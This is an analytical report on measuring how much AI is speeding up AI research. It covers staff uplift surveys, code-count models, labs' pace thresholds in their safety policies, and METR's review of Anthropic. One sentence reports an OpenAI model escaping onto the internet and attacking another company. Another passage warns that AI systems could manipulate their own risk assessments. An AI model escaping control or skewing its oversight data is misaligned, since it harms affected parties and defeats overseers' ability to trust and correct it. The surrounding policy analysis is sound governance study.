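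The first METR trial gives a rough idea of the possible error. Programmers thought their tasks took 0.80 times as long with AI, but the tasks actually took 1.19 times as long, so they overstated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. Correcting for an error of the same size would reduce Anthropic's 4x figure to 2.7x. Researchers at an AI company may judge their productivity better or worse than those programmers did, so this is only an illustration.

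Even the meaning of 4x is unclear. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* offers one interpretation, that AI helps Anthropic as much as if all its technical staff worked four times as fast. It argues that a gain of that size would be a reason to expect powerful AI much sooner. METR advises companies to define the question carefully, ask about value, and survey managers or productivity researchers rather than individual staff.

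### What eight times as much code implies

Anthropic also reports that its typical engineer merged 8 times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged in May 2026. Anthropic says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa tried to work out what that increase implies for research.

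He starts with a standard economic formula in which research requires both code and other work, such as thinking, planning and discussion:

research output = code^*β* × other work^(1 − *β*)

Here *β* is the share of their time that researchers spent coding before AI, which Kwa sets at one half. If the amount of other work stays the same, eight times as much code multiplies research output by 8^0.5, or about 2.83.

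The formula assumes that extra code helps even when nothing else increases. Suppose instead that every result needs code and other work in fixed proportions. A researcher used to spend 20 hours a week on each. If coding becomes 8 times as fast, the old amount of research takes 2.5 hours of coding and 20 hours of other work. The researcher can then produce 40/22.5 = 1.78 times as much in a week. In general, if a share *p* of the work becomes *s* times as fast,

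overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

This is Amdahl's law, which engineers first used for computers. Even if coding took no time, the researcher would have 40 hours for other work instead of 20, so research output and the amount of code needed could at most double. Since Anthropic's code grew eightfold, either the proportions are not fixed or much of the new code does not advance research.

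Kwa favours the first explanation because he assumes that researchers spend their time where it helps research most. He then varies how easily code can replace other work, measured by the elasticity of substitution. At low values, researchers need code and other work in nearly fixed proportions, and at high values either can replace the other.

| Elasticity of substitution | Coding speed-up needed to explain 8x code | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
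|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114x | 3.5% | 2.56x |
| 0.5 | 23x | 17% | 2.75x |
| 1 | 8x | 50% | 2.83x |
| 2 | 4.8x | 83% | 2.91x |
| 3 | 4.2x | 95% | 3.07x |

The uplift barely changes with how easily code replaces other work, because each assumption must be paired with a coding speed-up that explains the eightfold increase in code. If code replaces other work easily, a modest speed-up is enough because researchers spend most of their time coding. If it replaces other work poorly, the speed-up must be enormous, which frees time for other work.

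The estimate is more sensitive to the share of time that researchers used to spend coding. The basic formula gives an uplift of 1.9x if that share was 30% and 4.3x if it was 70%. The estimate also depends on whether a new line of code is worth as much as an old one. In METR's first trial, programmers wrote about 1.83 times as many lines per task with AI as without it (interval 1.22 to 2.57). The table below applies that figure to Anthropic, then shows the result if half of the remaining code has no research value. The last column uses Greenblatt's rule with compute held constant.

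| Assumption | Increase in useful code | Researcher uplift | Research speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every line is worth as much as before | 8x | 2.8x | 1.8x |
| Code is 1.83 times as long for the same function | 4.4x | 2.1x | 1.5x |
| Half of the remainder is also worthless for research | 2.2x | 1.5x | 1.2x |

Kwa's central estimate is an uplift of about 2.5x from coding agents alone, though he notes that others at METR disagree with his conclusion. AI may also help with other parts of research. If it made that work 1.3 times as productive, his 2.83x figure would rise to 3.22x.

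The code counts also show when output rose. Output per person was 2.5 times its old level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. Kwa's formulas, taken at face value, convert these figures into research speed-ups of about 1.3x, 1.6x and 1.8x. If a lab's software progress sped up mainly in mid-2025, something other than AI would therefore have to explain it. A speed-up in early 2026 would be consistent with AI as the cause, but also with a new computing cluster in the same months.

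### Anthropic's automation index

In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude carries out. The index grades work by degree of automation, from AL0 to AL5. At AL4, Claude leads the work under human supervision. Anthropic reported that the share of work at AL4 rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August.

An index like this tracks research more directly than a line count does, but it measures a share of work rather than a speed-up. If the 26% took no human time and AI had no effect on the rest, Amdahl's law would give a speed-up of 1/0.74, or 1.35x. The true speed-up could be higher, because Claude also helps with work that people lead. It could be lower if the lab gives Claude its less important work, or if supervision takes up much of the time saved.

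Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, and a change in the rater's bias could explain the rise. A newer rater might be more generous, or the same rater might struggle with a growing number of borderline cases. A rater that always mistook 10% of ordinary work for AL4 cannot explain the rise, because the February figure was under 1%. Anthropic could test for a changing bias by having one model rate the February and August records together, with the dates hidden, and having people rate a random sample.

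Anthropic ran a similar check on another measure that uses Claude as judge. For the measure, Anthropic selected 129 moments when a researcher had gone off course and asked models to suggest a better next step. The judge preferred Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion 51% of the time and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time. In 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a strong choice, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. The judge evidently doesn't always favour models, but the 64% comes from moments chosen because the researcher had done badly.

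Automatic grading can also pass work that isn't usable. METR's *Notes* include a March 2026 finding that project maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written code changes that passed a benchmark's tests.

### From faster researchers to a faster lab

Researcher uplift, even when measured accurately, overstates the lab's acceleration because research also needs experiments. Under Greenblatt's rule, a lab with unchanged compute needs a 3.5x uplift to double its pace, which is the AI-attributable acceleration at which Anthropic's own threshold applies. Kwa thinks this would basically require AI to do more than 90% of the coding. The rule's exponents are uncertain. If ideas and experiments had to grow in fixed proportion, a lab with no spare compute would gain nothing from faster researchers.

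In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how far research labour can replace compute, using data on four AI companies from 2014 to 2024. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive and suggest asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

People can also become the bottleneck. Anthropic reports that once Claude began producing more code, human code review started delaying work, and that staff now have more ideas than the company can pursue.

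AI may also speed up only some of the research that matters. Suppose two parts of training each use half the compute, and AI agents make one of them 10 times as efficient. Total compute falls from 100 units to 55, a 1.8x gain in overall efficiency. Making that part 100 times as efficient would raise the gain only to just under 2x. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt, a real acceleration that ends when the improved part no longer limits overall efficiency. They expect AI to help most where a computer can easily check the result, such as in making inference faster, and less in developing new architectures.

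### How strong the feedback loop is

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the feedback from better models to AI research could sustain an acceleration with no growth in staff or compute. They multiply three quantities:

loop strength = return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to efficiency

A strength above 1 means the acceleration sustains itself. The return to research is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. They set it at 1 because both efficiency and research effort tripled each year. The last term comes from Epoch AI's data on scores and training compute, which imply that doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index. With a return of 1, progress slows unless each doubling of efficiency also doubles research effort, so each point must raise research effort by about 15%.

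Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies showed no clear benefit from AI. If AI has raised research productivity fourfold since then, as in Anthropic's poll, each point raised productivity by about 9% (1.09^16 ≈ 4). The fourfold figure is probably too high, but even with it, the gain per point is below the 15% threshold.

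A loop that falls short of the threshold can still raise the pace considerably. With a strength of 0.56, a 1% gain in efficiency leads to another 0.56%, then 0.31%, and so on, for a total of about 2.3%. In the same model, if the loop's strength and training compute stay constant, the lab's long-run pace is 1/(1 − strength) times what it would be without feedback. The table compares several estimates. The one for METR's survey is based on the frontier rising 15 points a year.

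| Source of the uplift estimate | Extra research effort per index point | Loop strength | Long-run pace compared with no feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's poll, at face value | 9% | 0.56 | 2.3x |
| Anthropic's poll, converted with Greenblatt's rule | 5% | 0.31 | 1.4x |
| METR's survey, from 1.3x to 2x in a year | 3% | 0.19 | 1.2x |

These results depend on how fast software was already improving. If efficiency grew 10x a year, as Anson Ho guessed for training as a whole, and research effort still tripled, the return to research would be 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7.5% more effort per point. The poll would then imply a self-sustaining loop if taken at face value, but not if converted with Greenblatt's rule.

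The average over 16 points may also understate the effect of the latest models, because Cunningham and colleagues think each point now adds more than it used to. An uplift of about 12x over the same 16 points would reach their original threshold. Anthropic staff estimated 12x in October 2026, although newer models may have accounted for more than 16 points by then. In a summary of *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Whitfill and Cunningham say the effect of better models on the rate of algorithmic progress is the most uncertain part of the loop, and that they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

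### Measuring efficiency alongside its possible causes

Each kind of evidence has a different weakness, so a lab can learn more by collecting several kinds. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), proposes 14 metrics. The fifth is compute efficiency, the yearly percentage reduction in the compute needed to reach a given score on capability tests. The paper recommends measuring it for both training and inference, and including AI research skills in the capability tests.

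Chan and colleagues rate the metric as moderately to highly feasible, since a lab can start with models and tests it already has. Better estimates could require training extra models that the lab will never release. They also warn that the metric doesn't distinguish better algorithms from better data or larger training runs, and so cannot show that AI caused a gain. Some of their other metrics help with that:

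| Metric | What the lab records | How it helps to explain faster efficiency gains |
|---|---|---|
| 2. Trials | Results of people, AI systems and mixed teams on the same research tasks | Shows the effect of AI on those tasks |
| 6. Staff views | Reported productivity gains by task and team | Shows where staff think AI helps |
| 8. Time allocation | Hours spent coding, planning experiments, reviewing AI work and so on | Shows whether AI has changed how people work |
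| 11. Headcount | Number and seniority of researchers in each team | Tests whether more staff could explain the gains |
| 12. Use of compute | Division of compute among research activities | Shows whether AI systems are doing more of the research |
| 13. Capital share | Compute as a percentage of research spending | Can rise with automation, but also with any large purchase of chips |

Two labs might both find that their compute requirements have begun to halve twice as often. At the first, headcount and experimental compute started growing much faster shortly before the change, while researchers' use of AI stayed the same, so AI is an unlikely cause. At the second, staff and experimental compute kept growing at their old rates, but researchers moved from writing code to directing agents, and the agents used a growing share of the lab's compute. AI is a much more likely cause in this case,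 although the lab should still rule out better data and a single lucky discovery.

Time records would also improve Kwa's estimate. If Anthropic's researchers still spend about half their time coding, code and other work substitute for each other about as easily as his basic formula assumes. If coding now takes only 17% of their time, they substitute less easily than the formula assumes.

Headcount and compute shares can both mislead. Headcount may stay high or even rise as AI takes over more tasks, because the remaining human work becomes more valuable. Growth in a compute share can mislead when the share starts near zero. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. If that meant a rise from 0.1% to 10% of all research spending, research effort would have grown by only about 10% under the accounting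 in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, before counting any improvement in the models. OpenAI has not published the spending shares needed to check this.

Outsiders could estimate headcount and some compute use from public sources, but only the labs have records of staff time and internal AI use. Chan and colleagues recommend that governments develop systems for confidential reporting and perhaps publish only industry-wide totals. Compute use and capital share are among the promising metrics to report. Publishing only totals would protect company secrets but could hide an acceleration at a single lab.

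## Company thresholds and companies' own readings, 2023 to October 2026

GovAI's 14 metrics are a proposal, but some AI companies have already written measures of progress into their safety policies. Under the first such rules, companies used effective compute to decide when to retest a model for dangerous abilities. Since 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI have also had thresholds for the pace of progress. Anthropic set its threshold at twice the old pace, and by autumn 2026 its published estimate had reached about 1.7 times the old pace.

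### Retesting after a rise in effective compute

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules on catastrophic risk, Anthropic (2023) promised to pause scaling whenever it could no longer keep up with its own safety procedures. It defined scaling as any broad increase in a model's abilities, whether from more compute or better algorithms, so the promise covered software progress.

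To keep that promise, the company had to notice in time that a model was becoming dangerous. A model that passes a test today may improve before the next one, so the policy included a safety margin equal to a sixfold rise in effective compute. According to the forum post *DeepMind’s “Frontier Safety Framework” is weak and unambitious*, Google DeepMind chose a margin of at least 6x in 2024 for the same reason. A footnote in Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* equates a 6x rise with a model about 2 to 2.5 times as large. This fits the usual practice of increasing model size and training text in equal proportion, where six times the compute allows about 2.4 times as much of each.

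OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, also from 2023, allowed the company to release only models whose risk it rated medium or lower after adding safeguards, and to continue developing only those rated high or lower.

Triggering tests by effective compute instead of the calendar has the advantage that tests become more frequent when progress speeds up. Anthropic later estimated that from 2018 to 2024, training compute grew 4.2x a year and algorithms added another 2.8x, so effective compute grew about 11.8x a year. At that rate, a fourfold rise takes nearly seven months and a sixfold rise nearly nine. If the pace doubles, those times fall to 3.4 and 4.4 months.

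The rules were hard to follow in practice. Anthropic (2026) reports that, in the policy's first year, one round of tests finished three days after its three-month deadline, and some tests lacked basic techniques such as chain-of-thought prompting. In one domain, the company had not designed its tests to establish the 6x margin, because it had no method for confidently predicting what a model would do with more compute.

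In October 2024, Anthropic relaxed the rules. Alongside the fourfold trigger for effective compute, it let post-training improvements accumulate for six months instead of three before a full assessment, because frequent testing had left too little time for thorough testing. It used a fixed interval because it had no way to measure post-training gains, but that interval would not shorten if progress sped up. Anthropic lengthened it just as post-training was becoming more important. A month earlier, OpenAI had released its first reasoning models, whose gains came largely from post-training.

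### Anthropic's first threshold for pace

In the same update, Anthropic added a threshold for AI that can significantly advance AI development, and in March 2025 it split that threshold in two. A model reaches the lower level, AI R&D-4, if it can fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. The May 2025 edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* applies the upper level, AI R&D-5, if the effective compute of the world's most capable model grows as much in one year as it did in two average years between early 2018 and early 2024. Anthropic could act on an observed or projected increase.

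The company also put a number on the baseline:

4.2 (compute) × 2.8 (algorithms) × 3 (post-training) ≈ 35x a year

Two such years give 35², or 1,225x, which Anthropic rounded to about 1,000x. The threshold depends heavily on the factor of 3 for post-training, which was an informal estimate. If post-training had added 1.5x a year, the baseline would be about 18x and a true doubling of the pace would be about 310x. Measured against the 35x baseline, that doubling would look like a speed-up of only 1.6 times.

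Another weakness of the definition was that it referred to the world's most capable model, which might belong to a rival that keeps its training compute secret. It also had no separate test of whether AI had caused the faster growth.

### Three wordings in five months

Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026. Version 3.0 dropped the 35x figure and set the threshold at a model that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year".

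Readers pointed out that the threshold could mean doubling the rate at which AI capabilities improve or doubling researchers' productivity. Under Greenblatt's rule of thumb, doubling researchers' productivity with compute unchanged speeds up research by a factor of only 2^0.55, or about 1.5. In Anthropic's March 2026 poll, staff estimated their own gain in output at about 4x. Taken at face value, that would have put the company well past the threshold if it refers to productivity.

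Anthropic settled on the other reading in April. In version 3.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, a company-wide finding of "dramatic acceleration" has two conditions:

1. Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities as a whole to improve at twice the rate it would expect without significant help from AI.
2. The doubling is plausibly due in large part to automated research or engineering, rather than to more staff, more compute or generally higher productivity, so that the trend could lead to still faster progress.

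Anthropic's models would also cross the threshold, without any measurement of pace, if they could replace all the company's research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost.

In the policy's example of the doubling, compute and algorithmic efficiency each grow 3x a year, so effective compute grows 9x, and twice that pace is 81x. If compute still grows 3x, software must supply the other 27x, which is three years of software progress in one. In this case, Anthropic's doubling requires software progress to triple, which is the level Davidson treats as dangerous, whereas his alarm triggers when software progress doubles.

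The current wording, from July, is in version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which keeps the factor of two but adds a second baseline. Progress must now be twice as fast as both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and "the fastest rate of extended progress" it has observed without such help. An extended period covers at least three model generations. The trend must also seem likely to lead to greater acceleration, whereas the April version required only that it could.

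Anthropic made the change because the April wording handled one case badly. Ordinary research might be slowing down while AI makes up the difference, keeping the overall pace constant. Progress would then be much faster than without AI, but it would not be accelerating. The table gives three imaginary examples in index points a year, with AI as the cause in each.

| Pace expected without AI | Fastest earlier pace | Actual pace | April test | July test |
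|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 15 | 15 | 2.1x, crossed | 1x, not crossed |
| 10 | 15 | 24 | 2.4x, crossed | 1.6x, not crossed |
| 15 | 15 | 30 | 2x, crossed | 2x, crossed |

The July test is better at detecting a runaway feedback loop, which is what Anthropic wants it to do. It also avoids a false alarm that a 2018–2024 baseline could cause. Epoch AI's public index began rising nearly twice as fast in 2024, largely because of reasoning models, so a company that compared itself with the earlier period could come close to a doubling even if AI had done none of its research. With the faster period as the baseline, a doubling means 31 points a year instead of about 17.

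But the July test does not cover another danger. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on a July 2025 workshop, warns that automation leaves people less able to understand and control the research. In the first row of the table, AI supplies more than half of the lab's progress, so this danger may already be serious even though the pace has not changed.

Choosing the fastest earlier period as the baseline also tends to raise the threshold, because of random error in the measurements. Suppose a company compares four periods with the same true pace, and the random error in each measured pace has a standard deviation of 20%. The fastest will look about 21% faster than the true pace on average, so progress must reach about 2.4 times the true earlier pace to count as a doubling.

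### OpenAI's fivefold threshold

OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025 and reduced the number of risk levels to two, High and Critical. A model at the High level could make existing routes to severe harm more dangerous, and one at the Critical level could open unprecedented new ones (OpenAI, *Updating our Preparedness Framework*).

A model can reach the Critical level for AI self-improvement in two ways. OpenAI's leading indicator is a superhuman research-scientist agent. The lagging indicator, which measures pace, requires the model to bring about a generational improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time equal progress took in 2024, and to do so "sustainably for several months". OpenAI's example is a generation that takes four weeks, which implies about 20 weeks at the 2024 pace.

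A lab at that pace would make 15 months' worth of progress in three months and two and a half years' worth in six. If OpenAI waited for the lagging indicator, it would therefore go through several generations of models before confirming the acceleration. If compute and software contributed equally in 2024 and compute growth stayed the same, software progress would have to be nine times as fast for overall progress to be five times as fast. Forethought's median estimate is that fully automating AI research would initially make software progress eight times as fast, so the lagging indicator might not trigger even then.

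*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a forum post, objects that the threshold is too permissive and impossible to measure. OpenAI does not define a generational improvement, explain how to compare releases, or specify the number of months. The objection is fair, because one company could call each of its frequent releases a generation while another made the same progress in fewer, larger steps.

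The post proposes that OpenAI halt development when an independent body judges that METR's 50% time horizon has passed two months. This threshold would be clearer, but it can't be measured yet either. Two months is about 330 working hours, and METR considers its measurements unreliable above 16 hours. If the horizon doubled every four months, it would take about a year and a half to grow from 16 hours to two months.

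The table compares the thresholds.

| Policy | Baseline | Factor | How long | Must AI be the cause? | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Average growth in effective compute, 2018–2024 | 2x | One year, observed or projected | No separate test | Security against theft by states, and probably a written safety case |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | AI progress, 2018–2024 | 2x | One year | Yes, a model must be able to do it | External review if the company's risk report is heavily redacted |
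| Anthropic, April 2026 | Expected pace without significant AI help | 2x | Measured over a year, observed or expected | Plausibly, in large part | Same |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | The higher of that pace and the fastest over at least three model generations | 2x | Measured over a year, observed or expected | Plausibly, in large part | Same |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Progress in 2024 | 5x | Several months | Yes | Safeguards during development as well as at release |

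Google DeepMind organises its framework around critical capability levels, at which a model could cause serious harm without further protection. The 2024 version covered machine-learning research, autonomy, biosecurity and cybersecurity. The February 2025 version (Google DeepMind, 2025) requires the company to test how close its models are to those levels and to apply protective measures.

### What happens after a crossing

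Neither company's threshold works quite like Davidson's rule, under which a lab would pause unless it had strong protections. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework v2* comes closest to a pause. It requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of a Critical model during development, whatever the plans for release, and OpenAI cannot continue development under the framework until it has them.

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its general commitment to pause. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company had committed to stopping development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before the next capability level. Anthropic argued that if one company paused, the least careful developers could end up setting the pace.

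The policy now obliges Anthropic to delay in only two situations. The first is when Anthropic has, or will soon have, a model past the threshold and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It must then have a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the risk. It must then match their protections. Neither duty applies if a less careful rival is close behind. Anthropic says it would also strongly consider pausing in other cases.

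Anthropic's own plans for this level include ambitious security research, complete logs of its AI development, and systematic tests of whether its models have dangerous goals. It recommends that the industry as a whole go further, with developers able to argue convincingly that even top-tier states could not steal and misuse the model, and that insiders, up to the chief executive, could not misuse it. Anthropic also says that earlier thresholds that are easier to measure and have milder consequences might be sensible, but it has not set any.

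### The February 2026 Risk Report

On 10 February 2026, before it began to publish estimates of the pace of progress, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 did not reach AI R&D-4, the level of an entry-level researcher. It said that ruling this out was becoming "increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than it would like.

Later that month Anthropic published its first Risk Report under the new policy. In it, the company argued that there was very little risk that Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, would cause a catastrophe by automating research in any field. Its evidence included a survey of staff who used Opus 4.6.

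METR reviewed that part of the report with access to some unpublished material and criticised it for neglecting acceleration before full automation. It also judged that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because the sample was small, the questions were coarse, and Anthropic's framing could influence the answers. METR's earlier research had also shown that people judge such effects poorly. In addition, Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative answer.

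Sample size matters a great deal when a company wants to show that something has not happened. If none of 20 randomly chosen employees thought that a model could replace a researcher, up to 14% of all employees could still think so, at 95% confidence. If none of 100 thought so, the upper limit would be 3%.

METR nonetheless agreed with Anthropic's conclusion. It would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone, but by the time of the review it had more evidence, including its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a key field. That absence was informative because the model had been in use for some time. A company deciding whether to deploy a new model does not have that evidence. METR recommended larger and more detailed surveys, and other measures that would show a change earlier.

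### Estimates in the 2026 system cards

Anthropic has since included estimates of pace in its system cards, which describe the abilities and risks of new models. According to thezvi, Anthropic estimated a speed-up of 1.5x or more in the card for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, and about 1.7x in the card for Claude Haiku 5.5. The second figure compares the recent slope of Anthropic's internal capability index with the earlier slope.

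Both figures are below 2x, but not far below it. If Anthropic's figure of 1.7x had the same proportional uncertainty as Epoch AI's estimate for the 2024 break, its interval would run from about 1.2x to 2.8x. Anthropic's policy does not specify how confident the company must be that the pace has doubled. The company would act much later if it waited until the whole interval was above 2x than if it acted once a doubling was as likely as not.

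The words "observe or expect" could lead Anthropic to make the decision earlier. If the index has sped up by 1.7x and AI is taking over more of the research each month, the company might reasonably expect a doubling within the next year even though its data do not yet show one. But the policy does not limit how far ahead the company should look.

If training compute kept growing at its old rate and had contributed half of the earlier gains, 1.7x on the index means software progress was 2.4 times as fast as before. On those assumptions, Anthropic had already published a figure that implies a speedup above the factor in Davidson's alarm, although his baseline is 2020–23.

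A slope alone doesn't show that AI is plausibly a large part of the cause, which is the policy's other condition. It also doesn't give the second baseline, the pace Anthropic would expect without AI. If more staff and better data would have raised the pace to 1.2 times its old level anyway, the increase due to AI is a factor of 1.7/1.2, or about 1.4.

The readings were higher than some experts had expected. thezvi recalls that Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15x to 1.3x for 2026. However, a forecast of how much AI speeds up research is not directly comparable with a change in the slope of an index, which can have other causes.

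### OpenAI's research intern

In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that by its own measurements it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct the work and set the priorities. This is a claim about what its systems can do in research, which is harder to convert into pace. Help Net Security reported that people still had to step in during more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours.

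An intern of this kind is well short of the superhuman research scientist in OpenAI's leading indicator. It is also little evidence about the lagging indicator, since a company can automate many tasks and still be slowed by the wait for experiments. OpenAI's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. To show how close it is to its threshold, OpenAI would have to publish how long a generational improvement takes now and how long the same improvement took in 2024.

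### Can companies judge their own thresholds?

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of the policy, make the final decision on each risk assessment. A report needs approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that Anthropic consults, only if it relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose similar risks. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of leaders, oversees the framework and recommends safeguards. At both companies, the people who decide have reasons to want development to continue.

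Anthropic's policy guarantees an external review when a heavily redacted report covers a model past the threshold, but a model counts as past it only if Anthropic concludes that it is. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover a model that Anthropic wrongly judges to be below the threshold. Since April 2026, the Trust has been able to request a review at any time, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. The issue became pressing in November, when a METR researcher said that, on her reading, Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

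OpenAI faced a similar dispute over a different risk in July, after one of its models escaped onto the internet and attacked another company. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) describes disagreement over whether the incident met the Critical level for cybersecurity. One expert thought the threshold might require a more severe flaw, such as one that gives control of a computer's operating system. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network replied that if the incident did not qualify, OpenAI needed to explain how its threshold worked. Experts are likely to disagree more about a slope that depends on the choice of models and baseline than about a single attack.

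Companies do sometimes reach unwelcome conclusions about their own models. In September, OpenAI classed GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. Companies also have the best evidence. Anthropic knows its training compute, its unreleased models and where its improvements came from. A reviewer without those records could easily mistake gains from a new cluster or a better dataset for AI-driven acceleration.

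Anthropic revised its threshold twice in the five months after February 2026, while its models were taking over more of its research. It had good reasons both times and published every change. But the April version adopted the more demanding of two readings, and the July version can only make a crossing less likely, because it adds a second baseline to beat. If an outside body fixed the test in advance, a company would not be suspected of changing its threshold as it gets close to crossing it.

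Anthropic thinks that, in the long run, its industry-wide recommendations would work best if third parties decided which developers must provide risk analyses and whether those analyses are adequate. For now, it calls external review an experiment because there are no well-established organisations or procedures for it. Its reviewers must not have a financial interest in the company or close personal ties to its staff. They receive nearly unredacted reports, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. At least 200 employees see the unredacted version and can report problems anonymously.

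METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve developers that have published such policies. METR found that, in the three policies it compared, the developers said they intended to explore oversight by boards or third parties, which falls short of giving an outsider the decision.

The evidence may become less trustworthy as AI systems approach the threshold. Anthropic warns that by then they could do much of the analysis behind a risk assessment and might be able to manipulate the results. An outside reviewer who relies on the same logs and summaries could also be misled.

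Review also takes time. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, and each may describe the situation as it stood up to 30 days before publication. If the pace doubled just after one report's cut-off date, the next might not appear for seven months, by which time the company would have made as much progress as it would have in 14 months at the old pace. Anthropic must publish an analysis sooner, within 30 days, if it determines that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed, but this too depends on its own judgment.

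### What the law requires companies to disclose

According to GovAI, these company policies served as a foundation for laws including California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. But Toner and colleagues found that, as of January 2026, the early transparency laws did not focus on indicators of automated AI research, and outsiders depended almost entirely on what companies chose to release.

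Such releases can be informative but are hard to compare. One participant in the workshop, an employee of a leading AI company, said he used internal AI tools to create about a thousand practice environments for training future models, far more than he could have built alone. This is an example of AI helping with AI research, but nobody can convert it into a rate of progress without knowing the company's earlier output and the quality of the new environments.

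Part of the case for a legal duty is that companies often use new models for their own research before releasing them, and faster progress could widen the gap between what they have and what the public sees. Toner and colleagues warn that a large acceleration could happen in secret, with few visible effects until the resulting systems begin to operate outside the company. They recommend collecting existing indicators more systematically and developing new ones, including signs of automation inside companies as well as benchmark scores.

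More disclosure might not settle the argument, because the workshop's experts held different assumptions about how AI research works, and the same data could fit several of them. One expert could take a year of faster progress as the start of a feedback loop, while another could expect it to level off once the easier tasks were automated. Disclosure would at least let them examine the same figures, which they cannot do while each company chooses its own baseline and what to publish.

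## METR's investigation of Anthropic, August to November 2026

In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic said that its models had not reached the company's threshold for the pace of progress. According to 80,000 Hours, Anthropic invited METR to investigate that claim and gave the evaluators eleven weeks of access to its staff and data. In findings published on 5 November, METR concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI caused most of the increase. Anthropic removed much of the supporting evidence before publication.

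### What METR could see

METR's staff worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they put in the effort of about two and a half full-time people and held about fifteen interviews. METR's summary of the data it received, which thezvi quotes, includes:

- benchmark scores of internal models, with sample tasks and the amounts that agents spent on them
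- past figures for the efficiency and strength of pretraining and reinforcement learning
- training compute in many areas
- headcount, and which staff were responsible for which progress
- surveys of AI uplift by team, counts of code, and spending on running AI agents
- documents on research that AI systems did on their own

The past efficiency figures are especially useful because they allow an evaluator to measure software progress directly instead of inferring it from a capability index.

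Anthropic withheld a small number of items that it considered too sensitive, and the interviews left out particularly sensitive topics. Midway through the investigation, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion. METR worked closely with two Anthropic researchers, who collected data, ran analyses and commented on the work. METR believes they know more than anyone else at the company about measuring this kind of acceleration. Their help was valuable, but it meant that the company under review did part of the analysis.

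METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free access to its models, which METR used mostly for data analysis. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies.

According to a German reprint of its report's opening on uncutnews.ch, METR initially thought a clear acceleration would be surprising, because improvements get harder to find and progress depends on growing compute. Some other input would probably have to grow remarkably fast to cause one. After seeing the evidence, most of the staff on the project now think the pace of progress has roughly doubled, although they still disagree among themselves.

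### A steeper line since October 2025

The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025. The later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. At the earlier rate, the progress Anthropic made in twelve months would have taken about 23 months, with a 95% interval from 18 to 34.

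| Estimate | Acceleration |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's figure in the Claude Haiku 5.5 system card | about 1.7x |
| METR's figure from AECI, with newer unreleased models | 1.9x (95% interval 1.5x to 2.8x) |
| The same comparison under other analysis choices | 1.1x to 2.9x |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4x |
| METR's overall judgment | about 2x (1.3x or 3x would not surprise METR) |

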